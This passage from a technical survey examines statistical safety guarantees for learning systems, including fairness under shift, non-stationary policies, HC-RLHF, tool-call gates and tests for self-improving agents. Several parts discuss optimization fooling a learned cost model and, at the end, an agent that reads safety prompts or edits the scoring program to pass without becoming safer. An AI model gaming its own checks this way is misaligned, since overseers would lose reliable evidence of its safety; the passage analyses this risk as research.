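The published version, Shifty-ttest, is approximate in three ways. It uses the t-test, although Giguere and colleagues advise users with very few data to choose an exact interval instead. It computes the old proportions from the training data, although the theorem treats them as known. It also uses a numerical search to find the worst mix. The clinic could avoid all three approximations by computing a binomial bound for each age group at an error rate of 2.5% and weighting the bounds by the new proportions. The bounds are 27.1% for the older patients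 and 7.0% for the younger ones, which gives an exact upper bound of 15.0% overall, compared with 13.4% for the weighted t-test.

An experiment in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* used US census records from 1994 to predict who earned more than $50,000. The fairness constraints compared Black and white people, while the proportions of men and women shifted. With δ at 5%, Shifty's failure rate after the shift was always below 5%. Classifiers from ordinary Seldonian algorithms were fair on the original population but often unfair after the shift. Shifty's classifiers were as accurate as theirs, and it needed only slightly more data to return one consistently. In a second set of trials, Shifty was given only intervals for the new proportions, and each classifier was evaluated on the mix within those intervals that made it least fair. Shifty's failure rate again stayed within the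 limit, although it often returned NSF under some of the constraints.

Each data size had only 25 trials, so a failure rate below 5% means at most one failure. Even zero failures in 25 trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of 11%. Giguere and colleagues also designed the shifts to satisfy Shifty's assumptions, so that any failure would be due to the algorithm. The experiments therefore support the method but provide no evidence on how often real populations change in ways that satisfy those assumptions.

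A user who can't predict the mix can require a rule to meet the limit in every group separately. Such a rule meets the limit under any mix, but the requirement excludes every rule that harms more than 10% of older patients. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) offers an intermediate option. The paper defines a predictor as fair if its predictions remain stable when the composition of protected groups changes, and it derives guarantees that cover a range of compositions without requiring the user to know the one in deployment.

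Shifty's assumption fails if a disease becomes more common within one group. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) examines this case and finds that the effect depends on the definition of fairness. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people in each of two groups. If 10% of each group is sick, it flags 17% of each group. If the disease rate in one group rises to 30%, it flags 31% of that group and still 17% of the other, so it no longer satisfies demographic parity. Equalized odds compares the groups separately for sick and healthy people, so the change does not affect it at all, provided that the sick and the healthy in each group look the same to the classifier as before. A user who expects disease rates to change can therefore keep the guarantee by defining g in terms of equalized odds, without a new bound.

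### When the new policy changes the data

A new policy also changes the population of cases, because it takes different actions from the old one. This shift is easier to handle, since the designer knows exactly how likely each policy is to take each action. Importance sampling uses these probabilities to evaluate a fixed policy, and *Conformal Policy Control* uses them to determine how far a system may move towards a new one.

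The method starts with a policy the user knows is safe, records collected under that policy, and an untested optimized policy. It limits how many times more likely the system can be than the safe policy to take any given action. The algorithm starts with a low limit, which keeps the system close to the safe policy, and raises it to allow behaviour closer to the optimized policy, stopping before the estimated risk exceeds the user's tolerance. In use, the system proposes actions and randomly rejects some so that its behaviour matches the chosen limit.

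The guarantee holds for finite samples and doesn't require normality. But it bounds the expected loss, not the probability of returning an unsafe policy, so it doesn't satisfy the Seldonian condition. It also assumes that the choice of limit is stable (replacing one record hardly changes it) and that the environment is stationary (it responds to a given action as it did before).

### A world that keeps changing

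Suppose a rule's harm rate is 6% in January and rises by one percentage point a month. In records from January through May, with the same number of cases from each month, the harm rate averages 8%, and such a rule passes the binomial test more than half the time. When the clinic starts using the rule in June, its harm rate is 11%.

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, extended the Seldonian design to such cases. Their algorithm, SPIN, compares a new policy with the existing one at a chosen time in the future. With probability at least 1 − α, the policy that it returns should perform no worse than the existing one at that time. (Their α corresponds to the usual δ.)

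No algorithm can promise this if the world can change arbitrarily, because past data would then say nothing about the future. One possible assumption is that the environment changes only slightly from one episode to the next. Chandak and colleagues prove that a policy's performance then changes per episode by at most

L = γ R ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ).

Here R is the largest possible reward, γ is the discount that makes later rewards count for less, and ε_P and ε_R limit how much the environment's transitions and rewards can change. With R = 1, γ = 0.99, ε_P = 0.001 and a reward function that doesn't change (ε_R = 0), L is 9.9 on a scale from −100 to 100. After about twenty episodes, the bound allows almost any performance. Chandak and colleagues give an example that reaches the bound, so the formula can't be improved in general.

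They therefore assume that each policy's average performance follows a smooth curve over time. The curve is a weighted sum of known functions, such as sine waves, plus independent noise that may have a different distribution in each episode. Assuming a stationary world is the special case in which the curve is a horizontal line.

1. SPIN divides the data into a training set and a test set, and uses the training set to find the policy with the highest lower bound on future performance.
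2. For each past episode in the test set, it uses importance sampling to estimate how the candidate would have performed, and does the same for the existing policy.
3. It fits a curve to each series of estimates by least squares and extends it to the future episode.
4. It measures the uncertainty with the "wild bootstrap". This keeps the fitted curve, flips the sign of each residual at random, fits a new curve to the result, and repeats the process many times.
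5. It adopts the candidate only if the lower bound for the candidate is above the upper bound for the existing policy, with each bound at an error rate of α/2.

The guarantee is approximate because Chandak and colleagues prove that the intervals reach their stated coverage only as the number of episodes goes to infinity. Like DAEDALUS2, SPIN reuses its test data in later rounds. The smoothness assumption rules out sudden jumps, such as damage to a robot. The causes of change must also lie outside the system's own actions, which wouldn't hold for a recommender that changes its users' tastes. Standard goodness-of-fit tests can show whether the curve fits past data, but they can't rule out a future break in the trend.

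Chandak and colleagues simulated a recommender system in which the user's interests follow a seasonal cycle, and they tested several speeds of change. They compared SPIN with a similar algorithm that assumes a stationary world. The allowed failure rate was 5%.

| Speed of change | SPIN | SPIN without a safety test | Algorithm that assumes a stationary world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 9.4% | 0.0% |
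| 1 | 4.7% | 37.6% | 19.8% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 40.2% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 38.6% | 11.9% |

The stationary algorithm did worst when conditions changed slowly. Fast change makes past results vary widely, which widens the algorithm's intervals, so it usually keeps the existing policy. Slow change leaves the intervals narrow but still moves the average. Slow change alone therefore doesn't justify assuming stationarity.

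SPIN's failure rate exceeded 5% by less than two percentage points at the two higher speeds of change. The rates for SPIN and the stationary algorithm are averages over 1,000 settings of the tuning parameters, so both may have failed more often at some settings. When the environment did not change, SPIN improved on the existing policy by an average of 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the stationary algorithm. SPIN improved less because estimating a trend uses up data.

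These results support the sceptic on one point, because SPIN was much safer than an algorithm that ignored the trend, even though SPIN uses an approximate bound and reuses data. A tight, exact bound on past performance would not have made that algorithm safe, since its safety depended on future performance.

### New environments

A hospital group might develop a rule in some of its clinics and then introduce it in others. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas et al., 2021) presents Seldonian algorithms for this kind of problem, in which an agent trains in a set of environments and must then behave safely in new ones drawn from the same distribution.

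The sample size that matters here is the number of environments. Suppose the group has 40 clinics with 1,000 cases each, uses eight clinics to choose a rule, and finds that the rule stays within the limit in all of the other 32. The exact binomial upper bound on the share of clinics where the rule is unsafe is then 8.9%. Another million patients in the same 32 clinics wouldn't change that bound, but 59 clinics without a failure would lower it to 5%. Each clinic's harm rate is also an estimate, so the group needs a further correction for possible errors in judging the 32 clinics safe.

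The group could instead limit the average harm rate across clinics. The observed rate in each clinic is between 0 and 1, so Gaffke's bound applies exactly, with a sample of 32. Both guarantees require that the group chose its 40 clinics as if at random from all the clinics where it might use the rule. If all 40 are large city hospitals, neither guarantee extends to rural ones.

### Tampered records

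Safety tests do not check whether the data have been altered, so someone who alters them may be able to get an unsafe solution approved. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) found that some existing methods were extremely sensitive to even a few corrupted data points, and proposed an algorithm that resists corruption better.

### Harm that the constraint leaves out

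Thomas and colleagues state that their framework doesn't address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. In their insulin experiment, for example, the user asked the algorithm not to increase low blood sugar. It didn't, but the settings it returned often increased the time spent with high blood sugar. For the patient and starting ranges in that experiment, reducing low blood sugar tended to raise high blood sugar, and vice versa. When they started from a wider range of settings that contained worse values, the algorithm reduced both.

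A user can guard against known harms by adding a constraint for each, and the guarantee is exact if the bounds are exact. But each added constraint makes the algorithm more likely to return No Solution Found (NSF), and a user can write a constraint only for a harm that someone has thought of and recorded. Writing one is even harder when g relies on a learned model's scores instead of recorded harm.

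A lender may approve equal shares of two groups and still leave one of them deeper in debt a year later. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) defines g by such delayed effects. Its algorithm, ELF, limits the probability of returning a model that is unfair by that definition. According to UMass Amherst, ELF was the first method to do so without knowing in advance how predictions influence long-term outcomes. The user still has to choose how long to wait before measuring outcomes, since one year of follow-up won't reveal a harm that emerges after two.

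An average can also hide rare, severe cases. Under the clinic's 10% limit, a rash and a death each count as one harm. The safety test therefore can't distinguish between two rules with a harm rate of 8%, even if one causes only rashes and the other kills one patient in 200. A separate limit for deaths solves this exactly but needs far more data. To show with 95% confidence that a rule kills at most one patient in 1,000, the clinic needs about 3,000 cases without a death.

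For harms that vary in size, such as costs, g can measure the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, known as conditional value at risk. Exact bounds exist for this too, but they depend on the few cases in the tail. With 800 cases, a bound based on Massart's inequality must allow for up to 4.3% of the population having the worst possible outcome without appearing in the sample. That 4.3% would make up most of the worst 5%, so the bound would be close to the worst possible outcome.

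Choosing these limits takes knowledge of the field. When NeurIPS (2020) accepted the paper by Ozisik and Thomas, the meta-reviewer suggested warning casual readers that a mathematical guarantee doesn't replace a domain's safety requirements. Diabetes treatment, for example, would still need medical oversight.

### When the old system is not safe

Counting NSF as safe is harmless if the old system is acceptable. Suppose instead that the clinic's old rule harms 15% of patients and a new rule would harm 11%. The new rule is still over the limit, so the safety test will probably reject it. The clinic will then keep the more harmful rule, even though the algorithm has met its guarantee.

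The clinic can avoid this by requiring only that the new rule do no more harm than the old one. The 2019 reinforcement-learning algorithm and SPIN both use such relative constraints. If the records show what each rule would have done in every case, the difference between the two rules is −1, 0 or 1 per case, and an exact bound on its average is available. However, a relative limit is only as strict as the old system is good. When Thomas and colleagues repeated their insulin experiments on ten simulated adults, they used the same initial settings for everyone, which were poor for some. For those patients, a new policy could count as safe if it was no worse than a bad one. SPIN has the same limitation over time, since it keeps a deteriorating policy until it can show that another will do better.

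Sometimes there is no old system, as when a hospital has to treat a new disease. If the algorithm returns NSF, someone still has to choose a treatment, and the guarantee doesn't cover that choice. More data may help. ELF is consistent, meaning that if a fair model exists, the probability of returning one approaches 100% as the data grow. But this holds only in the limit, so the hospital can't use it to predict when it will have a solution. No confidence bound can provide a date either, because a safe solution may not exist. The hospital therefore needs to choose a fallback before it runs the algorithm, such as leaving each decision to a doctor, and to measure how often that fallback does harm.

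## Safety tests for language models and repeated retraining

A language model writes new responses that nobody has judged, so its developer usually has to score harm automatically. The safety guarantee then applies to those scores rather than to actual harm. Chittepu and colleagues take this approach in HC-RLHF, their 2025 algorithm for training a helpful language model subject to a limit on harmfulness.

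### How HC-RLHF trains and tests a model

HC-RLHF builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of making language models behave as people want. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training rewards the language model for responses that the second model scores highly. With a single score, a developer can't easily control how much harmlessness the training gives up for helpfulness. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) collects separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness and limits the average harm score during training. It doesn't give a probability that the finished model respects this limit, but HC-RLHF does.

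1. The developer trains a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model C, which scores harmfulness.
2. The algorithm splits the prompts into candidate data and safety data.
3. On the candidate prompts, it trains the language model for the highest reward while trying to keep (mean cost) + K × (standard deviation of cost) at or below a limit τ. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.
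4. The trained model answers each safety prompt once, and the cost model scores the answers.
5. If the t-test's upper bound on the average cost is at or below τ, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns NSF, and the developer can go back to the starting model.

(The pseudocode compares the bound with zero instead of τ. That makes no difference when τ is zero, but with a limit of −12 it would approve a model with an average cost of −1. The proof contains the same slip.)

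The multiplier K makes training deliberately pessimistic. With 128 responses in a training step and 4,000 prompts in the safety set, K is about 0.5, so training targets an average cost half a standard deviation below the limit. The safety test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations.

The penalty includes the standard deviation, which unusually low costs increase just as unusually high costs do. As a result, once a response's cost is more than two standard deviations below the average, making the response even less harmful increases the penalty.

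### A learned score in place of harm

The cost model learns from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula. For two responses to the same prompt,

Pr(raters call A more harmful than B) = σ(C(A) − C(B)),

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the costs are equal.

The predictions depend only on the difference between the costs. Adding 5 to every cost would change none of them, so the comparisons can't determine where zero lies. Yet with a limit of τ = 0, zero is the border between acceptable and harmful. Safe RLHF adds terms to the cost model's training that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out, so the position of zero in their version depends on incidental details of training.

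A relative limit would avoid this problem. For each safety prompt, the developer could subtract the cost of the old model's response from the cost of the new model's response, and require the average difference to be at most zero. Any constant added by the cost model then cancels out, even if it varies from prompt to prompt.

The average is also a poor summary of harm. If 95 of 100 responses have a cost of −10 and five have a cost of 50, the average is −7, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the cost model rates one response in twenty as very harmful. If the developer instead measured the share of responses with a cost above some cutoff, very harmless responses couldn't offset harmful ones, and the exact binomial test would apply.

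A more serious problem is that the safety test uses fresh prompts but the same cost model as training. Training favors responses that get low scores from this model, and some of those may be harmful responses with mistakenly low scores. This resembles testing a rule on the data that helped to choose it, except that here the cost model is reused. More safety prompts won't help, because the cost model's scores will have the same errors on them. In an appendix, Chittepu and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for reward models. When a language model is optimized too strongly, the predicted reward keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls.

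The developer could check for this by asking people to rate a random sample of the finished model's responses to fresh prompts. If the raters judge none of 230 responses harmful, the developer can conclude with 90% confidence that the raters would judge at most 1% of the model's responses to such prompts harmful.

Chittepu and colleagues used a second judge, GPT-4o mini, to compare models based on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. On 100 prompts, it rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's 46 times and more harmful 29 times, with 25 ties. Two equally harmless models would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. On helpfulness, HC-RLHF won 55 times and lost 30. The judge also rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful than that of the model before RLHF on 85 of the 100 prompts and more harmful on seven, so returning to that earlier model after an NSF would probably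 lead to more harmful responses.

### Normal scores and bounded scores

The theorem gives HC-RLHF the usual Seldonian guarantee, where "unsafe" means that the true average cost exceeds τ. The theorem assumes that the costs of individual responses are normally distributed. No cost model ensures this, so the algorithm is quasi-Seldonian under the rule against relabelling.

With 4,000 safety prompts the error is probably small. At δ = 10%, the Edgeworth formula predicts that the t-test fails with a probability of about

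10% + 12.5% × skewness / √n.

Even if the costs had a skewness of 5, this would be only 11%. A rare type of response with an enormous cost could still go unseen, as in the disaster example.

An appendix replaces the t-test with Hoeffding's inequality. A cost model can output any number, so the developer would have to clip its scores to a known range. Clipping them to between −20 and 20 would give a Hoeffding margin of 0.68 with 4,000 prompts. The limits in the experiments were two to four points apart, so an exact test would have been practical. Gaffke's bound would need only the upper limit of 20. With either bound, the guarantee would apply to the clipped scores and would assume that users keep sending the same mix of prompts.

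### Thirty trials without a rejection

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 30 times, each time on 1,000 prompts resampled from the same data. With τ = 0 and δ = 10%, none of the 30 resulting models was unsafe on a large held-out set, according to the cost model.

Thirty trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is at most 9.5%. This is just enough to support a limit of 10%, which requires at least 29 such trials. The resampling weakens the evidence because all the trials draw on the same pool of prompts.

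Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment gives almost no information about the test. A test that approved everything would have produced the same results. The candidates were likely to pass because the training target is about 25 times the margin that the test requires.

A second experiment used stricter limits with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but not −9 or −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. This shows that the pessimistic training can matter when the limit is hard to reach. But each limit had only one trial, and a single success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

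### Holding a new model close to a safe one

HC-RLHF has to accept or reject the model it has trained. With the method of *Conformal Policy Control*, a developer can instead deploy a system that lies between a safe model and the new one. If the safe model gives a response y the probability π₀(y) and the new one gives it π(y), the regulated system gives it a probability proportional to

min(π(y), β π₀(y)).

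The limit β sets how far the system may depart from the safe model. Changing β lets the same pair of models serve users with different risk tolerances without retraining. The calculation requires both models' output probabilities, which outside users of a commercial model often cannot access.

To choose β, the method adds an imaginary record with the largest possible loss, B, to the safe model's reweighted records, and keeps the weighted average loss within the tolerance α. The resulting guarantee is

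(expected loss) ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if someone replaced one record. The exact weights take too long to compute, so the experiments approximate them.

Controlling expected loss is much easier than giving a high-probability guarantee, as the clinic example shows. If all 800 records had equal weight, a rule with 79 harms would pass the expected-loss test, because (79 + 1)/801 is just under 10%. The binomial test allows only 65. A rule with a harm rate barely above 10% would pass the expected-loss test about half the time, compared with 4% for the binomial test. This hardly affects the expected harm, since such a rule is only slightly worse than the limit, but the clinic wouldn't have 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 10%.

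One experiment removed doubtful claims from GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions and limited the share of false claims among those that remained. A related method from the same paper also controls expected loss. It met the targets and often kept many more true claims than Learn then Test, which gives a high-probability guarantee instead. In another experiment, a 14-million-parameter language model proposed sequences in a simulated molecular design problem. Without regulation, more than 80% of its proposals became infeasible. Tolerances above 60% reduced this share and slightly improved the designs, because the model wasted fewer attempts. Such tolerances suit a design search but would be far too loose for medical advice.

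### Certifying which actions an agent may take

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and certify a gate that filters its actions. For example, an agent might carry out a tool call, such as sending an email or changing a database, only if the call's confidence score is high enough, and otherwise refer the decision to a person. *Available Guardrails* calculates how many labelled calls the developer needs to certify that at least 90% of the calls that pass such a gate are correct.

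Suppose 5% of the calls that pass the gate are wrong. For an 80% chance of certifying one tool at δ = 5%, the developer needs 179 labelled calls that pass. With fifty tools and a union bound, each tool needs 450. If the true error rate is 9% instead, each tool needs 13,407. An error rate close to the limit therefore increases the number of labelled calls needed per tool much more than testing many tools at once does. For an agent based on a 14-billion-parameter model, the gate stayed fully open when the required precision was 70% but almost closed at 90%.

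The developer can merge tools into groups to get enough data for each certificate, but has to choose the groups before certification. Across 64 simulated settings, choosing among proposed groupings with separate data, rather than with the data used to propose them, increased the share of traffic certified by an average of 4.8 percentage points. Both methods held out the final certification data, so reusing the earlier data made the gate certify less traffic but did not make it less safe.

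These certificates don't cover candidates that someone chose after seeing the certification data. If an agent fails certification and the developer improves it in response, the next certificate requires newly labeled data or a statistical correction for reusing the old data. Many developers now let agents make such improvements themselves, dozens of times in a row.

### Revising an agent against the same questions

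*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a loop that improves an agent for answering questions about long chat histories. The loop runs the agent on 50 questions and looks for the most common kind of failure. A language model then writes a repair, usually a change to the agent's instructions. The loop adopts the repair if it helps on those 50 questions and doesn't lower accuracy on 100 held-out ones. It tests later repairs in the same run on the same 100 held-out questions.

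In five runs with different splits of the questions, the language model wrote 44 repairs. Earlier checks removed 28 of them, and 14 of the remaining 16 passed the held-out check. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose by 5 to 10 percentage points in four runs and by one point in the fifth.

The check has no safety margin and counts ties as passes, so a repair with no effect would pass more than half the time. In the fifth run the loop adopted six repairs, one of which turned seven wrong answers right and six right answers wrong, which is what chance would produce. An exact paired test at δ = 5%, which compares the number of correct answers gained with the number lost, would have approved only two of the five final versions (11 gained and one lost, and 10 gained and two lost).

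Nakajima discloses that several dependent decisions used the same 100 questions, which can increase the error rate, and proposes testing the final version on a third set not used in the run. This would be a valid test of the final version, but not of the steps that led to it.

The held-out check also measures only overall accuracy. The repairs told the agent to trust the retrieved text and stop hedging, which could make it answer confidently when the text contains no answer. In the run that Nakajima analysed most closely, six held-out questions tested for this. The agent got all six right before and after the repair, but six correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 39%.

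Many held-out sets are even smaller. Most of those in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) contained four to eight cases, so a single case moved the score by 12 to 25 percentage points. The paper warns that such sets reveal little beyond gross failure. It claims a real improvement only for its largest suite, where the score rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, or only two cases, on 19 held-out ones.

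Checking on held-out data is still much better than not checking. According to *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026), an agent that evolved without this check scored 100% on the tasks it had practised on and 33 points lower on the test. The paper calls its selection rule "monotone-safe" because it keeps a new version only if the held-out score improves. The held-out score therefore cannot fall, but the agent's performance on new tasks still may.

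### Counting what a search could have learned

The safety data can be reused with an exact guarantee if the search receives very little information about them. Suppose the clinic tests one rule per round on the same 800 cases, and the search receives only a pass or fail result for each rule. As with DAEDALUS2, the number of possible rules doubles with each round, so ten rounds can produce at most 1,023 different rules. If the clinic divides δ among all of them, the union bound limits the chance of ever approving an unsafe rule to 5%. To pass, a rule could then have at most about 48 harms in 800 cases, compared with 65 for a single test.

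Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, use this idea in a method called REUSE. In each round, the search proposes K changes to the current system, and REUSE adopts at most one. The search never sees a score. REUSE saves much of the error budget by grouping the possible histories according to how many changes it has adopted, since long searches adopt few. In round t, after p adoptions, each comparison gets an error rate of

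α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × (number of ways to choose p of the earlier t − 1 rounds) × K^(p + 1)].

Here α is the highest acceptable probability of adopting at least one change that doesn't improve the system. With α = 5% and K = 8, the level in round 100 after three adoptions is about 4 in 10 quadrillion, but Hoeffding's margin at that level is only about 3.4 times as wide as for a single 5% test.

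Sun and colleagues tested REUSE in 200-round searches in which a language model proposed changes to improve a classifier of forest types. In 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation cases, a rule that adopted the best-scoring change made 75 false adoptions, nearly a fifth of all its adoptions, while REUSE made none. Both improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points over the starting system. A plain union bound over all 1,600 comparisons also made no false adoptions but gained only 2.35 points.

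Thirty runs without an error can't confirm that the error rate is within the 5% limit, since a rate of up to 9.5% remains plausible. REUSE adopted 3.2 changes per run, compared with 1.3 for the plain union bound. This is puzzling because, with eight candidates per round, REUSE's test is the stricter of the two from the first adoption onwards. Part of the difference probably arose because the two methods tested different candidates.

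REUSE loses its guarantee if a developer looks at the scores or reads the failed cases, because the number of possible candidates then becomes too large to count. Limiting the system's complexity still offers some protection, as it does in uniform convergence. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that distribution-free guarantees survive self-modification only if the complexity of all the models the agent could reach has a fixed limit. An agent that can enlarge its own model without limit would break that condition.

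### Any error, or a small share of errors

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) aims for the same guarantee as REUSE, that an agent never adopts a useless or harmful change, but requires valid new evidence for each candidate. The kth test is allowed an error rate of δ/(k(k + 1)), so the rates total at most δ over any number of tests. The paper cites the 2015 work of Thomas and colleagues as one of its foundations.

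Testing each revision can take a lot of data. By the paper's formula for a Hoeffding test, about 45,000 fresh examples are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement at δ = 5%. For the tenth test in a sequence, about 82,000 are enough. An exact paired test needs far fewer when the old and new versions agree on most examples. Even so, if each of an agent's tasks takes an hour to run, it isn't feasible to run thousands of tasks for every revision.

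*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) therefore offers a weaker guarantee, which limits the expected share of bad updates among those the agent adopts. A few adopted updates may be bad as long as most are not. The Seldonian condition doesn't limit this share. The paper's method, TRUST, allows later tests a larger error rate when the agent has already adopted many updates.

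Gao and colleagues compared several gates on three benchmarks with two language models, using 200 validation examples, 30 rounds and five runs per setting. The averages over the six settings were as follows.

| Gate | What it controls | Gain in score (percentage points) | Adopted updates that brought no improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Nothing | 23.6 | 45.6% |
| PACE | Error rate of each test | 22.4 | 1.1% |
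| SGM, Hoeffding version | Any error in the whole run | 2.8 | 0% |
| TRUST | Expected share of bad updates | 24.8 | 2.8% |

SGM, the method of Wu and colleagues, adopted only three updates in all its runs, so with 200 examples its strict guarantee left the agent almost unchanged. TRUST gained the most, but PACE, which doesn't correct for the number of rounds, adopted an even smaller share of useless updates.

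TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings in the experiment, an update counts as bad only if it lowers the true score by at least 10 percentage points, and up to 30% of adopted updates may be bad on average. The guarantee also assumes that reusing validation examples inflates a bad update's measured performance on them by at most two percentage points. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to find the right correction from data. The guarantee is therefore approximate, even though TRUST's betting test is exact on fresh data.

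### From better scores to safe revisions

All of these gates were built to protect performance, and Sun and colleagues leave safety measures to future work. A developer who uses one of them for safety has to decide what to compare each new version with.

A test that requires proof of less harm than the previous version would reject most revisions that leave harm unchanged. Allowing a small increase each time avoids this problem, but the increases can add up. If each revision may add one percentage point of harm, ten revisions can take a model from 5% to 15%. Wu and colleagues note that researchers who study updates to medical prediction models call this gradual decline "bio-creep".

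A fixed limit avoids both problems. The developer can require every version to stay below a 10% harm rate, whatever the previous version's rate was, and use the counting argument behind REUSE to test them all on the same data. The measure of harm has to stay fixed too, because if the developer retrains the cost model between versions, a score of −4 may mean something different each time.

The agent must also be unable to change the test. Wu and colleagues place the evaluation code, the confirmation data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that candidate changes can't rewrite. Their proof assumes that this layer works as intended. If an agent can read the safety prompts or edit the scoring program, it can pass without becoming any safer, and no confidence bound will show that this has happened.
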